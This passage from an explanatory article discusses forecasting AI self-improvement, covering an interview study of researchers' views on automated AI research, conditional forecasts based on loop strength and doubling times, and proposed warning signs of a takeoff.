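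Researchers at leading companies mostly thought the path to automated research was clear. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI lacking original ideas or being unable to tell good ideas from bad ones. Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly rejected the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. One company researcher defended the term "singularity" much as Vinge did, saying "I view it as an event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nobody outside can see.

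The disagreement between company researchers and academics is partly about the evidence and partly a result of who works where. Company researchers have seen firsthand how quickly their systems have improved, and some said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which benefit from investors' excitement. Academics face different pressures, and one said that colleagues who raised the subject risked being called crackpots.

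The study is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

Field and colleagues also asked what would change the researchers' minds. The most common answers were about programming, such as an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Others would look for a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, or for an AI that could train another model by itself. One said that if the length of tasks AI could complete kept doubling, people could put the date when it would manage 40-hour tasks "on a calendar", perhaps after five more doublings. Five doublings would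 take almost three years at METR's original estimate of seven months each, or 20 months at four months each.

### What people can forecast

A useful forecast can give a range of dates, the chance that the event never happens, and a definition of the event precise enough to check the result. The range should include uncertainty about the method as well as the data. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years left out uncertainty about the method, so anyone who took it seriously would have been far too confident.

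Conditional forecasts avoid some of the problems with predicting dates. For example, a takeoff can't happen within days if it needs several improvements that each require a three-month training run. This is useful even to someone who has no idea when a takeoff might start, and it helps people decide what to investigate.

Conditional forecasts can also be numerical. In the simple formula, the time left until growth becomes infinite is a fixed multiple of the length of the next doubling for any given loop strength. The multiple is about 29 at a loop strength of 1.05, nearly eight at 1.2 and two at 2. A company that measured its loop strength and doubling time could update its forecast after every doubling, although a minimum length for each round of research would eventually make the formula fail.

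Toner and colleagues suggest several warning signs. They rank the work of AI research in levels, from programming, through running experiments and having ideas, to deciding what a whole laboratory should do. Data on the highest level may appear only shortly before full automation, so they recommend watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. They also suggest tracking how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, and whether people keep finding new kinds of research work that AI can't do.

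The history of von Foerster's curve suggests watching the rate of progress as well as the level. If software efficiency starts doubling in less and less time without faster growth in staff or chips, the loop may have become strong enough to sustain itself. An observer would need to see several short doublings, since one could be luck.

That gives less warning when the loop is stronger. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days and an observer becomes suspicious after two doublings. At a loop strength of 1.2, nearly six months would remain before the mathematical end. At a strength of 2, 15 days would remain. If the observer then needed a month to check the figures, they would finish almost five months before the end in the slower case and two weeks after it in the faster one.
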